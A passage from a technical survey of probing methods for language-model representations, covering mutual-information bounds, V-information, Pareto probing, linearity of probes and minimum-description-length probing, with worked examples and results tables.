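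| The word's later-layer vector in BERT | the whole sentence | what the sentence reveals |
| The word's later-layer vector in a left-to-right model | the words up to and including this one | what those words reveal |
| All the vectors of one layer | the whole sentence | what the sentence reveals |

In every row, the whole sentence sets the upper limit on the information a representation can hold. In "I saw her duck", the last word may be a noun or a verb, and the sentence doesn't determine which. No layer of any model can determine it either, unless the model also received the surrounding text, which then counts as part of the input.

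Below that limit, a word's vector can gain information from layer to layer, because attention brings in other words. For example, if the input is equally likely to be "love is blind", "greed can blind love" or "love your neighbour", the part-of-speech tag of "love" has an entropy of 0.92 bits, since the word is a noun in two of the sentences and a verb in the third. The layer-0 vector for "love" shows only whether the word is first or fourth. The word is always a noun when fourth but equally likely to be a noun or a verb when first, so knowing its position leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty. The layer-0 vector therefore holds 0.25 bits about the tag, while a later vector in BERT can hold all 0.92.

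In a left-to-right model such as GPT, the later vectors for "love" also hold only 0.25 bits, because "love" is the first word in both of the sentences to be distinguished. The uniqueness assumption, which Pimentel and colleagues stated for BERT, fails here for single vectors. The missing information is still in the model, because the vector for the next word, "is" or "your", can distinguish the sentences. A probe of any size that reads only the vector for "love" will miss it.

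### Equal information in different arrangements

If two models hold the same information and a probe does better on one of them, the difference must lie in how they arrange it. A language of four equally likely phrases can illustrate this: "the run", "they run", "the walk" and "they walk". The task is to tag the second word, which is a noun after "the" and a verb after "they".

The tag has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing that the word is "run" gives 0 bits, since "run" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, and the same goes for "walk". Knowing the whole phrase gives 1 bit. Now suppose that two encoders each turn a phrase into a single number from 1 to 4:

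| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | the run (noun) | they run (verb) | the walk (noun) | they walk (verb) | 75% |
| Encoder B | the run (noun) | the walk (noun) | they run (verb) | they walk (verb) | 100% |

Both encoders give every phrase its own number, so both hold the full bit of information about the tag. The simplest probe on a line is a threshold, which assigns one tag to numbers below it and the other tag to numbers above it. On B, a threshold between 2 and 3 separates nouns from verbs perfectly. On A, the best threshold lies between 1 and 2 (or between 3 and 4) and mislabels one phrase in four.

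The threshold's result on A is far too low as a measurement of information. With the threshold between 1 and 2, the phrase below it is a noun, and two of the three phrases above it are verbs. The lowest cross-entropy such a probe can reach is 0.69 bits, so the lower bound is 0.31 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. The probe's error accounts for all of the missing 0.69 bits. A probe with three thresholds would classify every phrase correctly on both encoders and give a bound of 1 bit for each, the result Pimentel and colleagues want.

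A control task would detect the difference between the encoders. Suppose its random labels make every "run" a noun and every "walk" a verb. A single threshold then scores 100 per cent on A, where the two "run" phrases sit side by side, and 75 per cent on B. Selectivity is therefore −25 points on A and +25 on B. These values correctly reflect that word identity is easy to extract from A and part of speech is easy to extract from B. But a reader who took selectivity to measure the amount of grammatical information would conclude that A has none.

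### Why a failed probe does not show absence

Encoder A shows that a probe can fail even when the information is present. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, in an early paper that Belinkov quotes, read low accuracy as a sign that the information "is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues, whom Belinkov also quotes, add that the property may merely not be encoded in a useful way. That claim is easier to defend, but it concerns the information's accessibility rather than its presence.

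The same point applies to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's second layer with an untrained baseline, in which selectivity favoured the second layer and accuracy did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the probe was too weak to find the information that was there, and that a difference found with a linear probe shows only that ELMo makes the information more accessible. They explain some of their own results in a similar way. In six of the eleven languages they tested, their probes found slightly less information about part of speech in BERT than in word vectors without context. Under the theorem, BERT cannot contain less, so they attribute the result to limited training data.

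More data would not settle the matter by itself. Suppose a researcher labels a thousand tokens by tossing a coin for each. The labels have nothing to do with the vectors, so the mutual information is 0 bits and every probe fails on new tokens. Now suppose instead that coin tosses had fixed a label for every possible vector in advance. The vectors then determine the labels completely, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If no vector occurs twice in the sample, the two cases produce the same data. Repeated failure by strong probes is still evidence that the information is absent, but only if we assume that the true relation between vectors and labels is not arbitrarily complicated.

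### What samples can establish

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit in the other direction, on how much information anyone can show to be present. They consider any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a number, with the guarantee that for every possible distribution the number is a true lower bound on the mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They show that if $N$ is at least 50, then with probability at least 0.96 the number will not exceed

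$$2\ln N + 5.$$

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The limit holds for every such method, however large the true mutual information is.

Their proof also compares two distributions that produce indistinguishable samples. The first has a huge number of possible outcomes. The second keeps the most common ones but replaces the long tail of rare ones with a limited number of equally likely outcomes, so that it has roughly a constant times $N^2$ outcomes in total. Its entropy is therefore at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. In a sample of only $N$, a rare outcome will almost never appear twice under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. A method that must be right about both distributions therefore can't return more than the smaller entropy. Since mutual information never exceeds entropy, the same limit applies to methods that measure mutual information.

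The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the amount of information to be guaranteed. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a related proof. Guaranteeing 100 bits would require about 90 trillion samples.

The limit has little effect on probing for part of speech, because with 25,000 test tokens it is about 36 bits, and the English tags have an entropy of only 3.61 bits. It does matter for confirming the equal-information theorem by measurement, which would require showing that the vectors share all of a sentence's information. McAllester and Stratos estimate that an English sentence shares about 55 bits with its German translation alone, which already exceeds the 36-bit limit. The case for equality therefore has to rest on proofs or on direct searches for two inputs with the same vector.

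When mutual information is large, McAllester and Stratos recommend giving up a guaranteed bound and estimating it as the difference between two cross-entropies, much as a probing study does. On artificial data with 106.3 nats of mutual information, this method gave 104.2, while a popular estimator based on a lower bound reached only 4.85. But the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because either cross-entropy may be too high. For randomly paired news articles, the method gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information is never negative. Tag probing is safer because there are only a handful of tags, so researchers can estimate $H(T)$ by counting how often each occurs, and only one term depends on a trained model.

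McAllester and Stratos's closing remark also applies to claims that information is absent. Nobody can rule out that a model far better than today's would dramatically reduce the cross-entropy. Proving that much uncertainty must remain would mean proving that no such model can exist, and they find it unsurprising that such proofs are out of reach.

### What the theorem leaves open

Unlimited probes have a problem that also arises in experiments that intervene on a model. In causal abstraction, researchers map a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, change the states, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently complex map can match any algorithm to any network, assuming that every layer keeps different inputs apart and that some further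 conditions hold. They also found perfect matches for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The team, which includes Pimentel, writes that the probing literature never solved the problem of how complex a probe should be.

Pimentel and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the work they criticised can be understood another way. BERT may make the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract, even though it can't add any. Simple probes would then show whether the information is arranged so that later users of the vectors can take advantage of it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that many researchers who preferred simple probes had this in mind.

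They object that nobody had said exactly what "easier" means. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. Counting thresholds works for encoders A and B only if thresholds are the natural unit. A probe that checks whether a number is odd or even would tag every phrase correctly from A and only half of them from B, which reverses the ranking. The amount of training data matters too, because when the word vectors are random, a probe would have to see every word in the vocabulary to learn which word each vector stands for.

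They mention one possible exception, a paper from the same year by Xu and colleagues on the information that an observer with limited computation can use. They urge the field to define ease of extraction rigorously instead of focusing on probe size and amounts of information, and they acknowledge that they do not attempt a definition themselves.

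## The case for measuring information a limited probe can use

Encoders A and B have the same mutual information with the tags because mutual information does not account for how hard it is to compute a tag from a number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) fixes a set of allowed predictors and counts only the information that the best predictor in the set can use. This gives an exact meaning to the idea that BERT makes grammar easier to extract, which Pimentel and colleagues had found too vague. It also makes every result depend on which predictors are allowed.

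### Entropy relative to a probe family

Call the set $\mathcal{V}$. In probing it is the probe family, for example all linear classifiers. Each member $q$ turns a vector $r$ into probabilities for the tags, and it can also give probabilities when it receives no vector at all ($\varnothing$). V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach, with the vector or without it:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(t\mid r)}\right],\qquad H_\mathcal{V}(T)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(t\mid\varnothing)}\right].$$

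V-information is the difference between the two:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R\to T)=H_\mathcal{V}(T)-H_\mathcal{V}(T\mid R).$$

Xu and colleagues require the family to meet one condition, called optional ignorance. If a member can assign certain probabilities to the labels for one vector, the family must also contain a member that assigns those same probabilities for every vector. A linear probe can do this with its matrix set to zero, so that its output depends only on its offsets. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative, since a probe can always predict without using the vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

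An ordinary probe can reproduce the tags' frequencies with its offsets alone, so $H_\mathcal{V}(T)$ is the plain entropy, and V-information is that entropy minus the best probe's cross-entropy. Pimentel and colleagues used the same difference as a lower bound on mutual information and treated the probe's error as a shortfall. Xu and colleagues include the part of the error that comes from the family's limits in the measurement, because it reflects information the family can't use.

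Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the probes' log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, the error of an estimate from $N$ samples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The guarantee is stronger for families that fit random noise less well. McAllester and Stratos showed that mutual information has no comparable guarantee. A low score also becomes informative, because if a well-trained linear probe fails on plenty of data, linear classifiers can't use whatever information the vectors hold about the tag, even if a larger network could.

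### How processing can add usable information

Suppose someone intercepts messages encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, and wants to predict each message's topic. Unlimited computation would recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the topic. But if $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted version $X$ is nearly useless to it. With $d$ for decryption, Xu and colleagues write

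$$I_\mathcal{V}(d(X)\to T) > I_\mathcal{V}(X\to T)\approx 0.$$

This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which holds because anyone who has $X$ can first compute $d(X)$. To use this, a classifier would have to decrypt the message and then classify it, and no member of $\mathcal{V}$ can do both. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every such combination of decryption and classification, the inequality would hold for V-information too.

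A linear probe on a linear function of a vector is also a linear probe on the vector, so linear processing alone can't improve the best linear probe. If a linear probe improves from one layer to the next, the improvement must come from the model's non-linear steps or from other words that attention has brought in. Alain and Bengio's falling error rates in image networks fit this account, since they can be read as a rise in V-information from block to block.

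In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use the theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A table that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but BERT's vectors are far more useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

The four-phrase language shows the difference in bits. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain every probe that has one threshold and gives one set of tag probabilities on each side of it. The tag's entropy is 1 bit, and the best such probe has a cross-entropy of 0.69 bits on encoder A and 0 on encoder B. The usable information is therefore

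$$I_\mathcal{V}(A\to T)=1-0.69=0.31 \text{ bits,}\qquad I_\mathcal{V}(B\to T)=1-0=1\text{ bit.}$$

A layer that swapped the numbers 2 and 3 would turn A into B. It would leave the mutual information at 1 bit and add 0.69 bits of usable information.

### The problem of choosing a family

Odd-or-even probes would reverse the ranking of the two encoders, and V-information by itself gives no reason to prefer thresholds. (Methods that intervene on a model face the same choice, as Sutter and colleagues found.)

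Hewitt and colleagues accept that the reasons for choosing a family of probes must come from outside the theory. They treat a family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes structure, and make no claim about which family is correct. For example, one hypothesis is that, after a linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors equals the number of links between the words in the syntax tree. A good score supports the hypothesis, and the support is stronger when the relationship is simple and unexpected.

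This works well when a researcher has a hypothesis to test. It is less helpful for asking which of two models makes syntax more accessible, because the answer may change with the probe family.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues respond by training probes of many complexities and reporting all the results. They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank or the nuclear norm of its weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in the vector that affect the probe's output. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of those directions. To measure the complexity of a probe with hidden layers, they shuffle the real labels among the training tokens, retrain the probe, and record how many of the shuffled labels it memorises. Unlike a control task,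 this method can give two tokens of the same word different labels, and it measures accuracy on the training text.

Each probe then becomes a point on a graph, with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, or Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number, which is high when even simple probes are accurate. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting that number without the frontier.

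They compared BERT with one-hot vectors and with fastText, which gives each word type a single fixed vector regardless of the sentence. When they measured probe complexity by the nuclear norm, one or the other of these context-free representations beat BERT at tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes, and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was best for complex ones.

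The nuclear norm is a questionable measure of complexity, however. If a model's vectors were twice as long, a probe with weights half as large would make identical predictions and count as half as complex. One-hot vectors may have had a further advantage, because the probes first turned them into trainable vectors and the formula penalises only the matrix applied afterwards. Training could lengthen those vectors and keep the penalised matrix small. The vectors' length does not affect rank, and by that measure BERT had a larger hypervolume than one-hot vectors on tagging in all five languages tested.

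When Pimentel and colleagues measured probe complexity by memorisation, simple probes tagged words about as accurately as complex ones. They attribute this to the task. A dictionary that gives each word its most frequent tag from the training text gets 86 per cent of English tags right, and a similar dictionary gets 68 per cent of English dependency labels right. Context can add little on such tasks, so the researchers recommend dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the head of every word in the sentence.

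The parsing probe transforms each word's vector and scores every pair of words, but it cannot itself add context from the rest of the sentence. The table gives hypervolumes with complexity measured by memorisation.

| Language | Tagging, BERT | Tagging, fastText | Parsing, BERT | Parsing, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
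| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

BERT barely differs from fastText on tagging but is clearly ahead on parsing in every language except Marathi, which has a very small corpus. In English, random vectors for each word type score 0.39 on parsing, almost the same as fastText, so fastText's training on large amounts of text gives a parser hardly anything beyond the identity of the words. BERT's advantage on parsing is stronger evidence than a single accuracy would be, because it doesn't depend on one choice of probe size. Researchers still have to choose a family of probes, though, because they have to decide how to measure a probe's complexity. Pimentel and colleagues call this a very open problem.

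### Giving the probe the form of a model component

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, base the family of probes on the model itself. They argue that a probe should have exactly the form of the component that would take the vectors as input, so that it measures how much information that component could extract. A transformer's last step is a linear map followed by a softmax, so under this principle the probe for the last layer should be linear, while probes for earlier layers should take a different form.

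They apply the principle to syntax trees and attention heads. A head is one of several parallel units that compute attention weights in each layer, and heads are the only components that read more than one word at once. For words $i$ and $j$, a head computes the score

$$\alpha_{ij}=(K r_i)^\top (Q r_j),$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices that reduce each vector to 64 numbers. A softmax turns a word's scores into weights that sum to 1. The attentional probe has the same form but starts with random matrices, and training adjusts them to predict trees. It gives a tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its links:

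$$q(\text{tree}\mid r)=\frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{tree}'}\prod_{(i,j)\in \text{tree}'} w_{ij}}.$$

The English sentences average 15 words, and a sentence of that length has about 29 quadrillion possible trees. The matrix–tree theorem gives the sum in the denominator without listing every tree.

| Model | Best layer | Bits the probe could extract | Share of the estimated 31.2 bits |
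|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained differently. The probe could also extract most of the estimated information in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but not from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. V-information reflects this difference, but mutual information can't if the untrained model's vectors are also unique.

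The best English result fell sharply, to 23 bits, when Pimentel and colleagues used a smaller family of probes in which $K$ and $Q$ must be equal, as in earlier probes based on distances between vectors. With equal matrices, "love" attending to "blind" gets the same score as "blind" attending to "love", which makes it harder to tell a head word from its dependent. Real attention heads don't have this restriction, so earlier studies that imposed it probably underestimated what an attention head could extract.

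The percentages are less certain than the bits because they depend on an estimated total. Nobody can compute the true mutual information, so the 31.2 bits come from the best of 50 larger neural parsers trained on the same kind of vectors. A better parser would raise that total and lower the models' share.

The family contains every head that some setting of $K$ and $Q$ could produce, but BERT has only the heads it learned in training. When Pimentel and colleagues put BERT's actual attention weights into the formula for trees, no head's weights closely resembled a syntax tree, though several heads might each track part of one. The 28.0 bits are therefore an upper estimate of what one head extracts in one step, and do not show whether any of BERT's heads extracts that much.

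The principle doesn't determine which component to copy. After layer 7, several heads, an MLP and all the later layers work on BERT's vectors, and together they can compute far more than a single head. A probe that copied all of these components would be the most faithful to the model, but Pimentel and colleagues warn that its results could be uninformative. Its cross-entropy would exceed the true conditional entropy partly because of the probe family's limits and partly because training failed to find the family's best member. In a very large family, training would probably account for most of the excess, and the result would reflect the training more than what the model could use.

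### Is linearity a fact about models?

Most researchers still choose linear probes, usually on the grounds that models themselves read vectors linearly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a typical layer applies a linear function and then a non-linear one. A neuron in the next layer can therefore respond in a single step to a feature represented by a direction in the vector, while the model needs more steps to use a feature represented non-linearly.

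Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the linear family from a more general requirement. Suppose two models give identical output scores for every input, and each computes its scores as a matrix times its final vector, so that $\Lambda_* h_* = \Lambda h$. If the matrices have full rank and the final vectors span the whole space, we can undo $\Lambda_*$ to get $h_*$ as an invertible linear function of $h$. (If the scores also include offsets, the vectors may differ by a shift as well.) Because the two models behave identically, a sensible probe family should be able to read the same properties from both. The family must therefore stay the same when we stretch, rotate or shift the vectors. Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes' scoring functions must also form a finite-dimensional space, the family must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, which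 is 1 for linear probes.

This argument gives a reason to prefer the ranking based on thresholds, in which encoder B is better than encoder A. Stretching or shifting the number line turns a threshold into another threshold, but it breaks a test for odd and even numbers.

It doesn't single out linear probes, however, because degree 2 meets the requirement equally well. Lee and Kondor tested both degrees on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. They trained linear probes on single words and combined the scores of 30 probes for the subject and 30 for the verb. A linear combination ranked an agreeing pair above a non-agreeing pair 73 to 76 per cent of the time. Adding a product of two linear scores raised this to 90 to 96 per cent. The task was quadratic because agreement means that two values are equal, and no weighted sum can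 detect that. The words in each pair also came from different sentences, so the models had never processed them as subject and verb. The experiment shows that a linear probe can miss a relation between two properties even when it can detect each of them, but it doesn't show that the models store number non-linearly.

Lee and Kondor prove their result only for the last layer and leave open which family suits earlier ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find the same limit in other theoretical work on linear representation. In experiments, however, linear probes usually do best in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation why.

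Some apparent failures of linearity come from the researcher's choice of label. The survey describes an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers first used linear probes to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and accuracy was only 62 to 75 per cent. When they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99 per cent, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

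Lee and colleagues list other cases that are harder to explain away. In these studies, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. This is evidence against the strong claim that every feature has its own direction, but it is weaker evidence against linear probes, because a linear classifier can still identify each of seven points on a circle by its position.

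There is also a cost to making features linearly readable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a vector that is a sum of feature directions, with at most $k$ of $m$ possible features active at once. If the decoder can be non-linear, a number of dimensions proportional to

$$k\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is enough to recover every feature. A linear decoder needs at least a number proportional to

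$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

A linear probe for one feature also responds slightly to others, and this interference adds up as more features become active. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows almost with the square of $k$. A model short of dimensions could store more features at once if later layers decoded some of them non-linearly.

The case for treating linearity as a fact about the model is therefore good for the last layer, and for what a neuron in the next layer can detect in one step. Elsewhere, using linear probes is partly a convenience, and whether it does any harm depends on the property being probed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about the models. The choice matters more for syntax trees. In *Pareto Probing*, linear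 probes parsed less accurately than probes with hidden layers, and Lee and colleagues describe a non-linear version of the distance probe that recovered trees more accurately than linear probes in several languages.

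## The case for measuring the data and description length a probe needs

V-information depends on the best probe in a family, no matter how many labelled examples a researcher would need to find it. Two earlier results suggest that the amount of data and the size of probe needed are also informative. Zhang and Bowman's trained and untrained networks differed most when labels were scarce, and Hewitt and Liang could best distinguish real tags from random ones when the probe was small. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both on a single scale, in bits.

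### Sending the labels to Bob

Suppose Alice has the vectors for a text and the tag of every word, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe, she needs $\log_2\frac1q$ bits to send a tag to which the probe assigns probability $q$, so the length of the whole message is the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the words.

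But Bob has no trained probe, because training one requires the tags. So Alice has to send the probe too, and the description length includes the bits for both the probe and the tags. A probe that has memorised thousands of words lets her send the tags in few bits, but the probe itself takes many bits to send.

Without a probe, Alice could number the 45 Penn Treebank tags and send each word's tag using $\log_2 45$, or about 5.49, bits. For the 950,028 words of the training text, that comes to about 5.2 million bits. Voita and Titov compare this uniform code with two more sophisticated ones.

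The variational code sends the probe explicitly. Alice could list every weight to many decimal places, but this would be wasteful, since many weights can change a good deal without affecting the predictions. She instead sends a probability distribution $\beta$ over the weights and pays only for how far it departs from a prior $\alpha$ that Bob already knows:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_\theta(t_i\mid r_i)}.$$

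The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the tags. Training minimises their sum, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the tags than it adds to the probe. The method Voita and Titov use also removes whole units from the probe when they add more bits than they save.

The online code never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree on its architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the tags at 5.49 bits each, and both of them train the same probe on those tags. She uses this probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the tags. If the blocks end at words $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S = n$ and there are $K$ tags, the total is

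$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=n_s+1}^{n_{s+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{\theta_s}(t_i\mid r_i)},$$

where $\theta_s$ are the weights after training on the first $n_s$ words. The amount sent roughly doubles at each step. A representation from which a probe learns quickly gives a short code, because good predictions start early.

### Real tags and random labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. In each pair, the first number is for real tags and the second is for the control task, in which every word type has a random tag. The codelengths are in kilobits.

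| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags. This makes sense, because layer 0 has no context, and a word such as "love" has one random label but two real tags. Codelength puts the tasks in the opposite order, at 163 kilobits for the tags and 267 for the random labels. The probes show why. After pruning, the hidden layers had 33 and 49 units left for the tags, but 214 and 137 for the random labels. (Voita and Titov describe the control codes as at least twice as long, which is true of layers 1 and 2 but not of layer 0.)

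But the control task guarantees some of this difference. Random labels can't be compressed, so if a text has $V$ word types and each label has an entropy of $H$ bits, any code needs at least $VH$ bits on average. With 40,000 types and 4 bits per label, for example, the minimum would be 160 kilobits for any model, so a long control code alone isn't evidence about ELMo. The increase from 267 to 612 kilobits across the layers is better evidence, and it fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity is harder to read from higher layers.

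Codelength is most useful for comparing layers 1 and 2 on the real tags. Their accuracies are so close that the order depends on the probe's random starting weights. With one random seed, layer 1 scored 97.48 per cent and layer 2 scored 97.31; with another, layer 1 scored 97.38 and layer 2 scored 97.48. Layer 1's codelength was clearly shorter across all five seeds. Layer 1 may still owe its lead to word identity, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, because a shortcut to the tag also shortens the code.

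The comparison at layer 0 holds up well when the probe changes. In eight of ten combinations of depth and width, accuracy was higher on the random labels than on the real tags, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The variational code for the tags stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits. Codelength for the random labels varied more, with the online code ranging from 275 to 438 kilobits, because narrow probes are worse at memorising.

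### Trained and untrained models

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept layer 0 but had random weights above it. They used seven tasks, five of which appear below. In constituent labelling, the probe predicts the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase. In semantic role labelling, it predicts the part a phrase plays in an event, such as who did something. In coreference, it predicts whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Each cell gives the results for layer 0, the untrained layer 1 and the trained layer 1, with codelengths in kilobits.

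| Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 483 / 273 / 209 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1181 / 877 / 603 | 1149 / 1081 / 570 |
| Dependency labels | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 158 / 103 / 80 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 411 / 306 / 228 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 57.4 / 54.5 / 50.3 | 60 / 65 / 51 |

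On part-of-speech tagging, the probe is only 2.1 points more accurate with the trained layer than with the untrained one, but the untrained layer's online code is 53 per cent longer. Voita and Titov conclude from such results that codelength reveals differences that accuracy hides. Some of the contrast comes from how accuracy is usually reported, though, since the same 2.1-point gap means that the probe makes almost twice as many errors with the untrained layer.

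The results also show how much a random network achieves by mixing each word with its neighbours. Under the variational code, moving from layer 0 to the trained layer 1 saves 274 kilobits on part of speech, and moving to the untrained layer saves 210, or 77 per cent as much. Under the online code the untrained layer's share is 62 per cent. For constituents, its share is 53 per cent under one code and 12 per cent under the other. Voita and Titov conclude that the codes agree, and the trained model is indeed better under both in every comparison but one (coreference from layer 2 under the variational code). However, the codes can give very different estimates of how much of the improvement comes from training.

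### Which bits describe the probe?

The variational code has a separate term for the description length of the probe. To find this length in the online code, Voita and Titov subtract the cross-entropy of the probe trained on all the data from the total code length, since this cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to send the tags if Bob already had that probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same split and pictures the description length as the area between the learning curve and its final level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this area as a rough measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

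It isn't obvious that the subtraction gives the description length of a network's weights, because an online code encodes only labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that this reading had been only a heuristic, and they prove a version of it. When the trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of its weights. Probes don't always meet this condition. For example, "love" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb at ELMo's layer 0, so no probe can fit the labels perfectly there.

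### Surplus description length

Codelength also depends on how many labels Alice has to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show this by plotting a probe's loss, its average cross-entropy on new data, against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing result is one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the loss the curve approaches with unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, and the online codelength is roughly the area under the curve up to $n$ examples. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking by loss or by codelength can depend on $n$.

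One of their examples concerns a label that says whether a hidden selection from 100 bits contains an odd number of 1s. The first of two representations is a single bit that matches the label 90 per cent of the time, so each label takes 0.47 bits to encode, however many examples the probe has seen. The second is the 100 raw bits. A probe can work out the hidden selection from 100 independent examples by solving linear equations. Each of those labels takes 1 bit to encode, and later labels take none. The noisy bit therefore gives a shorter code than the raw bits for up to 213 labels, and a longer one after that.

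The same reversal happened with ELMo. Layer 0 gave the shortest code for part of speech with 461 labelled words, 12 per cent shorter than layer 1's, but the longest with 474,838 words, 76 per cent longer than layer 1's.

Whitney and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to decide in advance what loss would count as solving the task. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after $i$ examples and $\varepsilon$ is this tolerance, the surplus description length is

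$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Surplus description length counts only the bits above a set tolerance for each label. Suppose a probe needs 2 bits to encode each of the first 100 labels and 0.5 bits for each later one, because half a bit of uncertainty is unavoidable. Its codelength is 650 bits for 1,000 labels and 5,150 bits for 10,000. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the surplus is 150 bits in both cases, because the unavoidable uncertainty no longer counts against the representation.

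The method can also show when there is too little data. With 461 words and a tolerance of 0.1, it gave only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers. With 474,838 words, layer 2 had 2.6 times the surplus of layer 1, and layer 0 still did not reach the tolerance.

However, the ranking can now depend on the tolerance. In the example with 100 bits, a tolerance of 0.5 gives the noisy bit a surplus of zero and the raw bits a surplus of 50 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1, the raw bits have a surplus of 90 bits, but the noisy bit never reaches the tolerance, so its surplus is infinite. Whitney and colleagues accept this dependence because choosing a tolerance makes the researcher's goal explicit. When there is no obvious goal, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance.

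Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing a tolerance by subtracting the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=L_{\text{online}}-n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

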